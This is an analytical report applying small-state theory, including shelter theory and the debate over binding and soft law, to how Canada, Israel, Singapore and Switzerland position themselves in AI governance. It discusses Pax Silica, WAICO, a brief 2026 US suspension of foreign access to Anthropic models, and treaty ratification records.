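# Small-state theory and AI governance: Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland

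## What makes Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland small states in AI?

Small-state theory is the part of international relations that deals with countries unable to secure themselves alone. It took shape during the Cold War, when scholars asked how weak countries survived between two nuclear superpowers, and it has since been extended to trade, law and international organisations. Scholars use it to try to explain how such countries choose whose protection to accept, which rules to press for, and how closely to align with each of two rivals.

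Artificial intelligence is a new case for small-state theory. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models, comes mainly from American companies, followed by Chinese ones. Other governments have to make policy for a technology whose most advanced models are developed mainly outside their jurisdiction. Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland are a good test of the theory because all four are rich and strong in research, so if any countries other than the United States and China could set their own terms, these four should be able to.

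If governments ever negotiated limits on frontier AI, each of the four countries would have to decide whether to join early or hold back and mediate between Washington and Beijing. Small-state theory can help with that decision only if all four are small states. That classification needs defending for Canada, which is usually called a middle power.

### Size, self-image and relationships

The oldest way to identify a small state is to measure its size. Cold War scholars used population, territory, GDP and military strength, according to *Studying Small States*, a paper on Iceland's security policy in the journal *Nordicum-Mediterraneum*. The cut-offs vary widely. The Commonwealth's is usually 1.5 million people, which would exclude all four countries, while *Studying Small States* counts 34 small states in Europe alone, including the Netherlands, with 18 million people. The measures can also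 give different results for the same country. Israel is small in territory and population but not in military strength.

A second approach counts a state as small if it sees itself as small. Singapore fits easily. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that Singapore had started a digital programme within the Forum of Small States, a grouping of 108 UN members that dates from 1992. Canadian governments have preferred the term "middle power" since the 1940s. Self-image is good evidence of the role a government wants, but weaker evidence of what it can get.

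The third definition is based on relationships. The political scientist Robert Rothstein argued in 1968 that a state is small because of the position it occupies in its own eyes and in those of others, not because of any particular quality. Iceland has less power than Denmark, which has less than Germany, so Denmark is small in relation to Germany but not to Iceland. On this view, a small state is the weaker party in a lopsided relationship whose terms it cannot change alone.

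A state that is weak in this way can still have some leverage. Iceland relied on the United States and NATO for its defence throughout the Cold War, and *Studying Small States* describes it as something of a free rider. Yet in the Cod Wars, its fishing disputes with Britain between 1958 and 1976, Icelandic politicians risked their relationship with NATO and won control of their fishing grounds. Iceland had this leverage because its position in the North Atlantic was too valuable for its allies to lose.

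Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, offered a different yardstick in his 1969 essay *Lilliputians' Dilemmas*. He ranked states by their influence on the international system:

- **System-determining** states shape the system by their own acts.
- **System-influencing** states cannot dominate it but can move it, alone or with others.
- **System-affecting** states have little hope of that alone, but can make a difference through small groups, alliances or international organisations. These are Keohane's middle powers.
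- **System-ineffectual** states, his small powers, can do little except in groups so large that no single member counts for much.

The ranking has some self-image in it too, since Keohane asked what a state's leaders believe they can achieve.

The United States and China form the top tier in AI. The second tier includes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print them. Either could disrupt the whole industry through its one specialty. None of the four countries in this report holds a chokepoint on that scale. Canada belongs in the third tier. Singapore and Switzerland probably do too when they work in small groups, but in a forum of 108 states each has less than one percent of the seats.

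Canada is a small state only in relation to the United States, whose economy is about thirteen times larger. It has the world's second-largest territory and roughly its tenth-largest economy. It sees itself as a middle power and is one in Keohane's ranking. A middle power ranks below the great powers but can still influence outcomes, usually through coalitions and institutions.

A country can be both a small state and a middle power. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes middle powers in AI as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. All four countries fit that description. "Middle power" refers to what a country may achieve together with others, while "small state" refers to its position when it faces a stronger party alone. Canada, for example, is a small state when it bargains with Washington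 over access to chips, but acts as a middle power when it drafts a text with a dozen other governments.

A fair but limited objection, I think, is that this makes nearly every country small, since Germany, Japan and Britain also depend on American chips and models.

 The definition sorts relationships better than it sorts countries, and some countries have more to bargain with than others.

### Why researchers are not enough

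Developers need compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) to build and run AI models. The table below compares the four countries with the United States and China. Population and GDP are rounded figures for 2025. The talent column, from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, gives the share of LinkedIn members who list AI skills or hold AI jobs. The compute column draws on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), a survey of the world's known AI computing clusters.

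| | Population (millions) | GDP (US$ trillions) | AI talent, 2024 | AI supercomputer capacity, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 41.5 | 2.3 | under 1.5% | part of the remaining 10% |
| Israel | 10.1 | 0.6 | 2.0% | part of the remaining 10% |
| Singapore | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6% | part of the remaining 10% |
| Switzerland | 9.1 | 1.0 | under 1.5% | part of the remaining 10% |
| United States | 342 | 30.8 | under 1.5% | about 75% |
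| China | 1,405 | 19.5 | no figure | about 15% |

Both AI columns are rough. LinkedIn members are not a representative sample of any workforce, and the survey of clusters covered only a fraction of the world's capacity and is already old for this industry. But the gaps are large enough that they would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal.

Israel and Singapore had the highest concentrations of AI talent in the Stanford ranking, ahead of the United States. But the American population is 34 times Israel's, so even with a tenth of Israel's concentration, the United States would have over three times as many specialists.

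The cost of training frontier models does more to make these states small in AI than their populations do. A frontier model is no cheaper to train for a country of six million people than for one of 342 million. If the necessary data centres cost an illustrative $50 billion, that would be about a sixth of one percent of a year's output in the United States, 2 percent in Canada, 5 percent in Switzerland and 8 percent in Israel or Singapore. The chips would also need replacing within a few years. A company could raise the money abroad, but its foreign investors and chip suppliers would then have a say in what it did, which would make the relationship unequal again.

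Researchers can also work for foreign companies. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal did much of the early work on deep learning, the method behind today's models, but American companies did most of the scaling up. Swiss public institutions trained an open language model, Apertus, on a national supercomputer in 2025. It was an achievement, though Apertus was still well short of the most capable models. Chatham House finds that middle powers are short of nearly every critical input, including talent, data and chips, and that none can match American or Chinese spending. It adds that even the United States and China cannot be fully self-sufficient, which is why smaller countries can hope for some leverage.

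### What a restraint regime would ask

A restraint regime is an international agreement whose members limit or pause their development of frontier AI, or open it to inspection. They might, for example, cap the computing power used for any one model. A country that trains no frontier models could still contribute, because signing would place obligations on it.

A small state that accepted a ceiling on AI models would give up the option of building models above it later. How much that matters depends on how high the ceiling is. A high one would not affect a project like Apertus, while a low one could restrict national programmes that governments have already paid for.

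It would also have to let inspectors into data centres on its soil. Large training runs use many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could check physical evidence such as the number of chips and the power they draw. Foreign cloud companies own many of these data centres, and their customers include banks, hospitals and armed forces. The host government would need legal powers over the owners and a way to protect secrets unrelated to frontier AI.

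Finally, a small state would have to refuse to host laboratories that relocate to avoid limits elsewhere. A company facing a limit on its AI work in California would have the money and the motive to move, and a country with good universities, dependable courts and a solid electricity grid would be an attractive destination. All four countries have these. The company would still need chips, so the danger is smaller if the exporting countries control where chips go. If they do not, a single government that let such companies in could undo much of what the others had agreed.

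### Pax Silica and WAICO

Governments have meanwhile been joining two blocs, neither of which is a restraint regime. The American-led bloc, Pax Silica, deals with AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and aims to reduce reliance on China. The State Department launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding declaration, which MDDI (2025) described as non-binding.

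Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed in early 2026, and the EU and Germany followed in June. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, counted 25 signatories by August. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Totals vary partly because some governments took part without signing, as Taiwan did at the launch. Bean defends the initiative but concedes that it has produced few tangible results. He describes it as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with a common declaration and separate bilateral agreements between Washington and each partner.

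The AI Opportunity Statement (in full, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*) is a separate document, which 35 governments signed around the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026. Signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", plan to expand access to compute and agree to explore exporting their AI technology together. The news service MLex, in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That is awkward for a government that might later want limits on frontier AI, but the wording is soft ("we aim", "we intend") and nothing in it forbids signatories from accepting inspections.

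China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan.

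WAICO is more formally organized than Pax Silica. It has a council that makes decisions, a secretariat that carries them out, and a permanent seat in Shanghai. It is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, though its members pledge to uphold the UN Charter. Its priorities are providing training and technology to developing countries, matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI. SESEC leaves open whether this will lead to real pluralism or to the spread of Chinese standards.

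Israel and Singapore are founding signatories of Pax Silica. Canada attended the launch as a guest and remains an observer. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* counts Canada's absence from the signatories among the initiative's "worrying omissions". Switzerland was neither a signatory nor an observer as of November 2026, and the EU's signature does not cover it because it is not an EU member. Canada or Switzerland may still have signed the AI Opportunity Statement, since at least ten governments signed that statement but not the Pax Silica declaration.

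None of the four appears on SESEC's list of WAICO members. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) told parliament on 9 September 2026 that the country had been invited to join WAICO and was still considering it, although some lists show Singapore in both WAICO and Pax Silica. A country can formally join both. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration on 26 June and the WAICO agreement twenty days later. By August, however, the United States was preparing to tell its partners to choose between the two.

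### What the theory predicts

Small-state theorists make four main predictions about countries in this position. Small states seek shelter, meaning political, economic or societal protection from a larger state (the patron) or an international organisation. They prefer binding rules, because a rule that holds for everyone reduces the advantage of being strong. They free-ride when they can, enjoying a shared benefit that others provide. They hedge between great powers, keeping useful ties with each without finally committing to any, to protect themselves against uncertainty. A related claim is that small states can broker between rivals, helping them reach or keep an agreement by hosting talks, carrying messages, drafting text or verifying compliance.

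## What does shelter theory predict about access to AI?

Baldur Thorhallsson, a political scientist at the University of Iceland, developed shelter theory to explain why small states attach themselves to larger ones. Besides protection from invasion, small states look abroad for loans, markets, diplomatic help and new ideas, because they cannot produce enough of these at home. Most countries now have to look abroad for advanced AI as well. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could cut off access to two of the most advanced American models in an evening.

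### How the theory works

*The Theory of Shelter* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2018) starts from the weaknesses that come with a small population, some of them political. A small state has a small army, little territory to fall back on and few diplomats, and it may be unable to study an issue properly before negotiating on it. As an extreme example, *Small State Foreign Policy* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2017) cites a report that only two of the Tuvaluans working in newly independent Tuvalu had university degrees.

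A small state's economic weakness is its small home market. The country has to trade, usually in a narrow range of products, so a bad year in one industry hurts the whole economy. Small states also have a societal weakness, which other theories tend to neglect. A small population trains fewer specialists and comes up with fewer new ideas, and it falls behind if it loses touch with the outside world.

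Each weakness has a matching kind of shelter. Political shelter is military or diplomatic backing, and can include international rules that restrain strong states. Economic shelter includes aid, emergency loans, a shared currency and access to a bigger market. Societal shelter is the flow of people and knowledge, for example through university places abroad.

Shelter can make a crisis less likely, reduce the damage when one comes, and speed up the recovery. For instance, an ally's air base helps prevent a crisis, and an emergency loan helps limit the damage.

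Ordinary alliance theory is mostly about military threats, and about whether weak states bandwagon (join the strongest or most threatening power) or balance (join others against it). Thorhallsson and Steinsson argue that small states are fundamentally different from large ones. They choose partners for domestic reasons too, such as the need to run a competent administration, and they gain more from international organisations than large states do. A small state may therefore want a patron even when it faces no military threat.

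Shelter has drawbacks. The provider may attach conditions or demand loyalty on matters the small state would rather decide for itself. An unattractive patron can damage the small state's reputation, and memberships take up the time of its small civil service. Thorhallsson and Steinsson count a relationship as shelter only if its benefits outweigh these drawbacks, which makes the theory harder to test.

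### Iceland

Thorhallsson developed shelter theory mainly by studying his own country, Iceland, which has no army and had about 330,000 people when he was writing. American troops arrived there during the Second World War, and Iceland and the United States signed a defence agreement in 1951. *Shelter Theory and Iceland* puts the American base's contribution at 2 to 5 percent of Iceland's GDP. According to *A small state in world politics* (Thorhallsson, 2018), Iceland also received more Marshall aid per person than any other country, and the United States helped it get around the lending criteria of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In return, Iceland hosted a foreign base that divided its politics for decades.

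Between 2006 and 2009 Iceland lost help at all three moments. The United States closed its base in 2006, over strong Icelandic objections, which weakened Iceland's protection against future crises. When Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, its central bank asked the US Federal Reserve for a currency swap, an arrangement for borrowing dollars against its own currency. The Fed refused, although it had offered swaps to Switzerland and the other Nordic countries. The EU also declined to help, saying that Iceland was not a member. During the recovery, Britain and the Netherlands held up IMF assistance in a dispute over their citizens' lost savings, and the Nordic states went along with them.

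In response, Iceland sought shelter from several partners. It kept the 1951 agreement, set up its first defence budget, did more within NATO, and arranged air patrols and maritime cooperation with its neighbours. It applied to join the EU nine months after the crash, but a new government halted the talks in 2013. Icelandic leaders also considered a Russian loan, which they never received, and Iceland became the first European country to sign a free-trade agreement with China. Thorhallsson judged that, as of 2018, Iceland had still not found shelter comparable to what the United States had provided.

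Thorhallsson concludes that organisations may be safer protectors than a single state, because they spread the risk and bind their larger members with rules. But his evidence is mixed. Ireland, which belonged to the EU and the euro, got help faster than Iceland in 2008, but the Nordic states sided with Iceland's creditors even though they were its closest partners.

The common Nordic labour market did work. Icelanders already had the right to take jobs in the other Nordic countries, and large numbers left, which eased unemployment at home. They didn't need anyone abroad to approve this during the crisis, whereas the currency swap depended on officials in Washington agreeing to it at the time.

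Iceland's history shows that a patron can withdraw its support and that the small state may then look widely for other help. This history is weak evidence for the theory, since Thorhallsson also used it to develop the theory. *Studying Small States* notes that researchers have applied the theory to Armenia, Cuba and Singapore as well, but a handful of cases is still limited evidence.

*Do Small States Need 'Alliance Shelter'?* (Thorhallsson and Bailes, 2017) compares the five Nordic states, and the comparison shows another limit of shelter theory. These states have similar political systems and populations of at most about 10 million, yet they chose different protectors. Iceland, Norway and Denmark joined NATO in 1949, while Sweden and Finland stayed out. Denmark, Sweden and Finland later joined the EU, but only Finland adopted the euro. In 1949, shelter theory would have predicted that all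 five would look for shelter, but not where they would find it.

### What counts as shelter in AI

The three kinds of shelter translate fairly easily into AI. They differ a good deal in how quickly a patron could take them away.

| Kind of shelter | What Iceland received | Equivalent in AI | How quickly a patron could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | A US base, NATO membership, diplomatic backing | Security guarantees, and access to the strongest models for cyber defence | Model access: within hours |
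| Economic | Marshall aid, loans, market access | Chips and cloud services | Cloud services: quickly. Chips already delivered keep working, but new ones stop coming |
| Societal | University places, foreign ideas and social policies | Jobs and study abroad, published research, downloadable models | Jobs and visas: within weeks or months. Nobody can recall published work |

Political shelter now includes software. A model that is good at finding flaws in code lets a government repair its systems before an attack, and it can also help during the attack and the recovery. But a patron has to trust the recipient. Thorhallsson and Steinsson write that the United States withheld intelligence from Iceland early in the Cold War because Iceland could not store it safely. A small government asking for early access to a powerful model could face the same objection.

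For AI, economic shelter mostly means access to hardware. In 2025 Washington required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then later reversed the decision (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. A friendly government has less to fear from such rules than China does, but the rules can change quickly.

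Iceland's experience suggests that the last column of the table matters most. A country is safest relying on what it can use without new permission, as Icelanders could use the Nordic labour market. It can keep running a model it has downloaded whatever the developer's government decides, but it can use a model on a company's servers only as long as the company and the company's government allow it.

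The value of shelter also depends on the alternatives. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy and two colleagues (2026) use the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap ones. If the gap is small, losing access to the best model is a nuisance. If it is large and progress is fast, they expect the United States to restrict access more aggressively, and a country without guaranteed access could be in serious trouble.

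The theory is only useful here if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. At least four follow from it:

- Small states will ask their patron for assured access to frontier models. The prediction fails if they are content with ordinary commercial contracts even after a cut-off.
- A small state that loses access will hold on to its patron and look for additional providers. It fails if most such states do nothing, or if they drop American suppliers altogether.
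- Small states will turn to international organisations for AI more than large states do. It fails if size makes no difference.
- Countries with firmer access will do better, for example by recovering faster from cyberattacks. It fails if countries without such access do just as well.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In early June 2026 the American company Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 9 June it released two models, Mythos 5 and a more limited public version called Fable 5. Three days later the US government ordered it to block foreigners' access to both.

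Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

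The Commerce Department issued the order as an export control directive. Anthropic said the government had cited national security authorities, but did not say which statute or regulation. American export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which probably explains why the order applied to people living in the United States.

The next day, Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique, which had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the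 problem. Foreign governments had no more say in the decision to block access than Anthropic's other customers did.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). They had lasted eighteen days. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, apparently under government pressure, and the administration later lifted that restriction.

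The order affected all three kinds of shelter. Governments lost a tool for cyber defence, and businesses lost a product they had started to use. Foreign researchers at Anthropic could no longer use their own company's models, so a Canadian or Israeli engineer in San Francisco lost access along with everyone in Toronto or Tel Aviv.

But the episode was a mild test of shelter theory. It was short and did not coincide with a known emergency, whereas Iceland lost its base permanently and was refused money during a banking collapse. Americans also lost access, so Anthropic's domestic customers had a reason to want the order lifted.

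Americans may keep their access under a future order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey a similar order by blocking only foreigners, and there would be less pressure to reverse it.

### Staying, switching or joining institutions

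Iceland's behaviour after 2006 suggests that a state abandoned by its patron will try to keep what remains of that relationship while adding new ones. Switching patrons is rarer, because another power must be able to offer better shelter.

Iceland once made a similar change. During the First World War, Denmark still ran Iceland's foreign affairs, but Britain controlled the North Atlantic. In 1916 Iceland negotiated its own trade agreement with Britain, which agreed to buy Iceland's main exports at fixed prices and ensure supplies of coal and salt. *Iceland's external affairs from the Napoleonic era to the occupation of Denmark* (Thorhallsson and Joensen, 2015) describes this as British economic shelter.

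The only other possible patron in frontier AI is China, whose models are behind the American ones. Many countries can also use Chinese technology without making China their patron. Brookings points out that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are available at very low cost. A government could keep one as a backup and remain an American ally.

The agreements governments signed around the time of the withdrawal suggest they were staying with the patron. The EU and Kazakhstan both joined Pax Silica in late June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. The withdrawal did not deter either of them, though it is very unlikely to have caused their decisions. The EU had already argued over membership, which France opposed at first.

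Several larger economies are also building more of their own AI. Japan's Noetra project, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested, is developing models for robots and factories. South Korea is paying rival groups of companies to develop national models. On 30 July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion in public money. The EU had announced the programme in February 2025, so it was not a reaction to June either. These projects only partly reduce dependence. Noetra, for example, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

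There has been no comparable turn to international organisations, and it is hard to see which one could help. NATO can shelter Iceland because the United States brings its armed forces into the alliance. An AI organisation would have no frontier model to share without American or Chinese companies, and even with them it would need permission from Washington or Beijing. Pax Silica, with its separate bilateral deals, does not solve this. Thorhallsson's advice to prefer organisations therefore does not work well for frontier models, although it might work better for shared data centres or safety testing.

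Staying close to the patron can also limit a small state's cooperation with others. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Brookings, the draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment that members cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft does not mention China, and its wording is broad enough to cover joint projects among American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

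Iceland faced similar pressure in 2015, when Russia retaliated against Western sanctions by restricting imports from Iceland. Russia had been buying about a tenth of Iceland's seafood exports. The government considered dropping its support for the sanctions, but maintained it because Iceland depended more on the United States and the EU.

*Small states shelter diplomacy* (Pedersen, 2023) describes this as a dilemma between abandonment and entrapment. A small state that keeps its distance may get no help, while one that gets too close may have to follow policies it dislikes. America's AI partners experienced some abandonment in June and saw signs of entrapment in August.

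So far the evidence fits the prediction that states stay with their patron. This supports shelter theory only modestly, because bandwagoning, or inertia during an eighteen-day interruption, would have produced the same result. The evidence does not support the prediction that small states turn to organisations more than large ones do. It is too early to say whether countries with firmer access do better.

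### Can the theory explain anything after the fact?

A critic could say that shelter theory fits every outcome. Thorhallsson and Joensen write that a relationship does not count as shelter if its drawbacks outweigh its gains. By that definition, a state that stays with its patron must be getting shelter, and a state that leaves must have stopped getting it. Even a neutral country can fit, because international rules are also a form of shelter. Thorhallsson and Steinsson accept that the security policies of small states vary too much for any conclusion to apply to all of them.

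One reply is to treat the theory as an ideal type rather than a strict law, as Wivel and Ingebritsen suggest in *Why shelter theory matters*. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified picture that researchers can compare with real cases. That is reasonable for historians, but a government deciding whether to rely on American models needs something closer to a forecast.

One part of shelter theory could be proved wrong. Thorhallsson and Bailes expect a small state's prosperity to depend strongly on the shelter it can find. Iceland seems to count against this claim, because it recovered fairly quickly from the 2008 crash and within a decade had one of the highest growth rates in Europe, although it never replaced its American shelter. A defender could answer that Iceland still had an IMF loan and access to the European single market. To test the claim fairly, researchers would need to decide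 whether that counts as a lot of shelter or a little before they look at the growth figures.

Researchers could do the same for AI. They could record now whether each country has contracts with guaranteed access, chips in its own territory, and downloaded models that its engineers know how to run. They could then see which countries cope best with the next withdrawal of access or large cyberattack. If the well-sheltered countries did no better than the rest, that would count against the theory.

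### Do larger states seek shelter too?

The other common objection is that small states are not special in seeking shelter. Western Europe, including Britain and France, welcomed American protection after 1945, and the historian Geir Lundestad called the result an "empire by invitation". In AI, Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica. If powers of that size seek shelter as Iceland does, smallness may not explain much of this behavior.

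The usual answer is that large states need less shelter and have more to fall back on, which is partly true. American technology companies rely on Korean memory chips, Japanese materials and European chipmaking machines, so the United States would hurt itself by cutting off those suppliers' access to AI. Most smaller countries have much less to bargain with.

But this answer gives up one of the theory's main claims, that small states are a fundamentally different kind of unit. South Korea and Switzerland then differ in bargaining power, and a small country with a vital product could have more of it than a large country without one. This version seems more accurate for AI, and it fits the definition of a small state as the weaker party in a particular relationship. It also gives a clearer forecast that, in the next withdrawal, Washington will make its first exceptions for countries that supply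 something it needs, whatever their population.

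## Do small states prefer binding international rules?

Countries that supply something Washington needs can bargain for access to American AI, and those that don't could still seek protection in rules that Washington has also accepted. Small-state theorists expect weak countries to want such rules more than strong ones do, and to want them to be binding. The four countries' record on this is uneven. Canada and Switzerland have ratified all five of the major arms-control treaties compared below, Singapore three and Israel none.

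### How a rule can protect a weak country

Without rules, a trade dispute between the United States and Costa Rica depends on which of them can hurt the other more. A binding rule makes bullying riskier, because a government that breaks it gives every other member a reason to object and may give the victim a legal right to retaliate. The rule also sends the dispute to judges, who decide whether a measure fits the text regardless of which country has the bigger market.

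In 1995 the United States put quotas on Costa Rica's underwear exports. Costa Rica would have had almost nothing to threaten with in a direct negotiation, but binding trade rules let it take the case to the World Trade Organization (WTO). It won in 1996 and again on appeal in early 1997, and the United States let the quotas lapse that March.

Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, was less successful. It won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005, but the United States did not lift them. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year in intellectual property rights, though it had asked for $3.4 billion. A small country can win a ruling and still lack the economic weight to make the other side comply.

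A strong country can also disable the procedure. The United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body in 2017. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear cases, so any appeal a losing government files now goes unheard.

Governments that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no AI treaty to invoke. Trade law probably would not have helped them either, because WTO members may restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, and the US government had justified the order on national security grounds. Many binding agreements contain a similar exception, which clearly covers frontier AI.

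### What strong and weak countries get from hard law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set out the standard account in their 2000 article *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*. They define hard law as law that is legally binding (obligation), is precise or can be made precise through court rulings or detailed regulations (precision), and gives a third party authority to interpret and apply it (delegation). An agreement becomes softer as any of these features weakens, so a vague treaty with no court can be softer in practice than a detailed voluntary code.

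Hard law makes promises more credible and saves governments from renegotiating the same issue every year. Its drawbacks include long negotiations and what Abbott and Snidal call "sovereignty costs", a government's loss of freedom to decide for itself. This loss tends to be greatest where national security is involved. Delegating decisions to a court or an inspectorate is especially risky, because nobody can be sure what it will decide later.

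Binding rules give weak states protection and some certainty about what stronger states will do. Weak states give up freedom of action in return, but they had less of it to begin with. Strong states can often get what they want without a treaty, so they give up more by signing a binding one and gain less protection. They still sign some, because keeping order through rules that others accept as legitimate takes less effort than coercing countries one at a time, and because they can try to keep control through weighted votes or permanent seats. Soft law is often the compromise, since it gives weak states a written standard and leaves strong states most of their freedom.

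Abbott and Snidal also argue that when governments don't know how a problem will develop, soft law lets them learn before they commit themselves. This matters a good deal for AI. A treaty that capped the number of computing operations anyone could use to train a model would be precise and fairly easy to check. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year. Members would then have to renegotiate the cap, where bargaining power would matter again, or let an international body lower it, which is the sort of delegation that strong states resist most.

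So the theory predicts that small states will accept more obligation and delegation than large states will on the same subject, not that they will want every agreement to be as hard as possible.

### Can a small diplomatic service use the rules?

Equal rights in a negotiation help a government less if it has too few staff to use them. Diana Panke, a German political scientist, has studied this problem in several organisations. Her 2010 book *Small States in the European Union* covers the 19 of the then 27 members that had fewer votes than average in the EU's Council. She used a survey of officials, interviews and case studies of individual EU laws. She found that small states had fewer staff and less expertise for each proposal, and often formed their positions late or not at all. But small states that chose a few priorities or had long experience of the EU were much more active than the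 rest.

Her 2013 book *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* is about the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote but participation was also unequal. The Assembly has six main committees and passes some 300 resolutions a year, so a mission with three diplomats cannot have someone in every committee, let alone negotiate the drafts.

AI diplomacy has become crowded in the same way. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes about six weeks in June and July 2026 that included a G7 summit, the second Pax Silica summit, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two other UN-linked events in Geneva, China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference and a series of Asia-Pacific digital meetings. The three Geneva events overlapped. The UN dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before it began.

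Once a binding treaty exists, however, it reduces the work. A government that can rely on one agreed rule does not have to negotiate separate deals with Washington, Beijing and each AI company. Small states can also share the work through regional groups, or assign their few staff where they matter most. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the UN dialogue in 2026.

Panke's findings are also less of a problem for Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland than for most small states, since all four can afford capable diplomats. The four are more likely to have too few engineers who can test a frontier model or judge an inspector's report. Poorer countries lack both. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN dialogue, while most other groups chose safety. That counts against the claim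 that small states mainly want rules, although the ranking covered governments of every size.

### Does a signature show a preference?

Lloyd Gruber's 2000 book *Ruling the World* raises a harder problem for testing the theory by counting signatures. Gruber argues that powerful states can often get others to join an arrangement without threatening them, by setting it up among themselves in a way that leaves outsiders worse off. The outsiders then join, although they would have preferred that the arrangement never existed. He calls this go-it-alone power.

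One of his main cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. Mexico had long avoided free trade with the United States. After the United States and Canada made an agreement in 1988, Mexican exporters risked losing sales and investment to Canadian ones, and in 1990 Mexico asked for a deal too. Canada then joined those talks, largely to avoid being left out of an agreement between the other two.

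A treaty database records the same signature from a government that wanted an agreement and from one that would have preferred none. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one government values a world without an agreement at 10, membership at 7, and staying outside while others go ahead at 4. It would block the agreement if it could, but it can't, so it joins and ends up 3 points worse off than before. Another government values a world without an agreement at 4 and membership at 7, so it joins gladly and gains 3 points.

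A government that campaigns for a rule before any great power has acted probably wants it, while one that joins after its trade is at risk may not. Another sign is what a government will risk to get a rule. In 1987 Canada's negotiators walked out of free-trade talks with the United States over how to settle disputes, and they came back when Washington offered binding review panels for certain import duties. In 2018 Canada fought to keep those panels when the United States wanted to scrap them. Canada may not have been free to stay out of a North American trade bloc, but it plainly preferred one with binding procedures.

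Gruber's mechanism could easily operate in AI governance. If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier models and sold advanced chips only to countries that joined, almost every small state would sign. Their signatures would not be evidence that they prefer binding rules.

### Five arms-control treaties and one on AI

The table below gives the months in which each country signed and ratified six binding treaties. Signing a treaty usually indicates that a country intends to join, and ratifying it binds the country once the treaty is in force.

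| Treaty | Canada | Israel | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Jul 1968; Jan 1969 | Neither | Feb 1970; Mar 1976 | Nov 1969; Mar 1977 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Jan 1993; Sep 1995 | Jan 1993; not ratified | Jan 1993; May 1997 | Jan 1993; Mar 1995 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Sep 1996; Dec 1998 | Sep 1996; not ratified | Jan 1999; Nov 2001 | Sep 1996; Oct 1999 |
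| Landmine ban | Dec 1997; Dec 1997 | Neither | Neither | Dec 1997; Mar 1998 |
| Cluster munitions ban | Dec 2008; Mar 2015 | Neither | Neither | Dec 2008; Jul 2012 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Feb 2025; not ratified | Sep 2024; not ratified | Could not sign | Mar 2025; not ratified |

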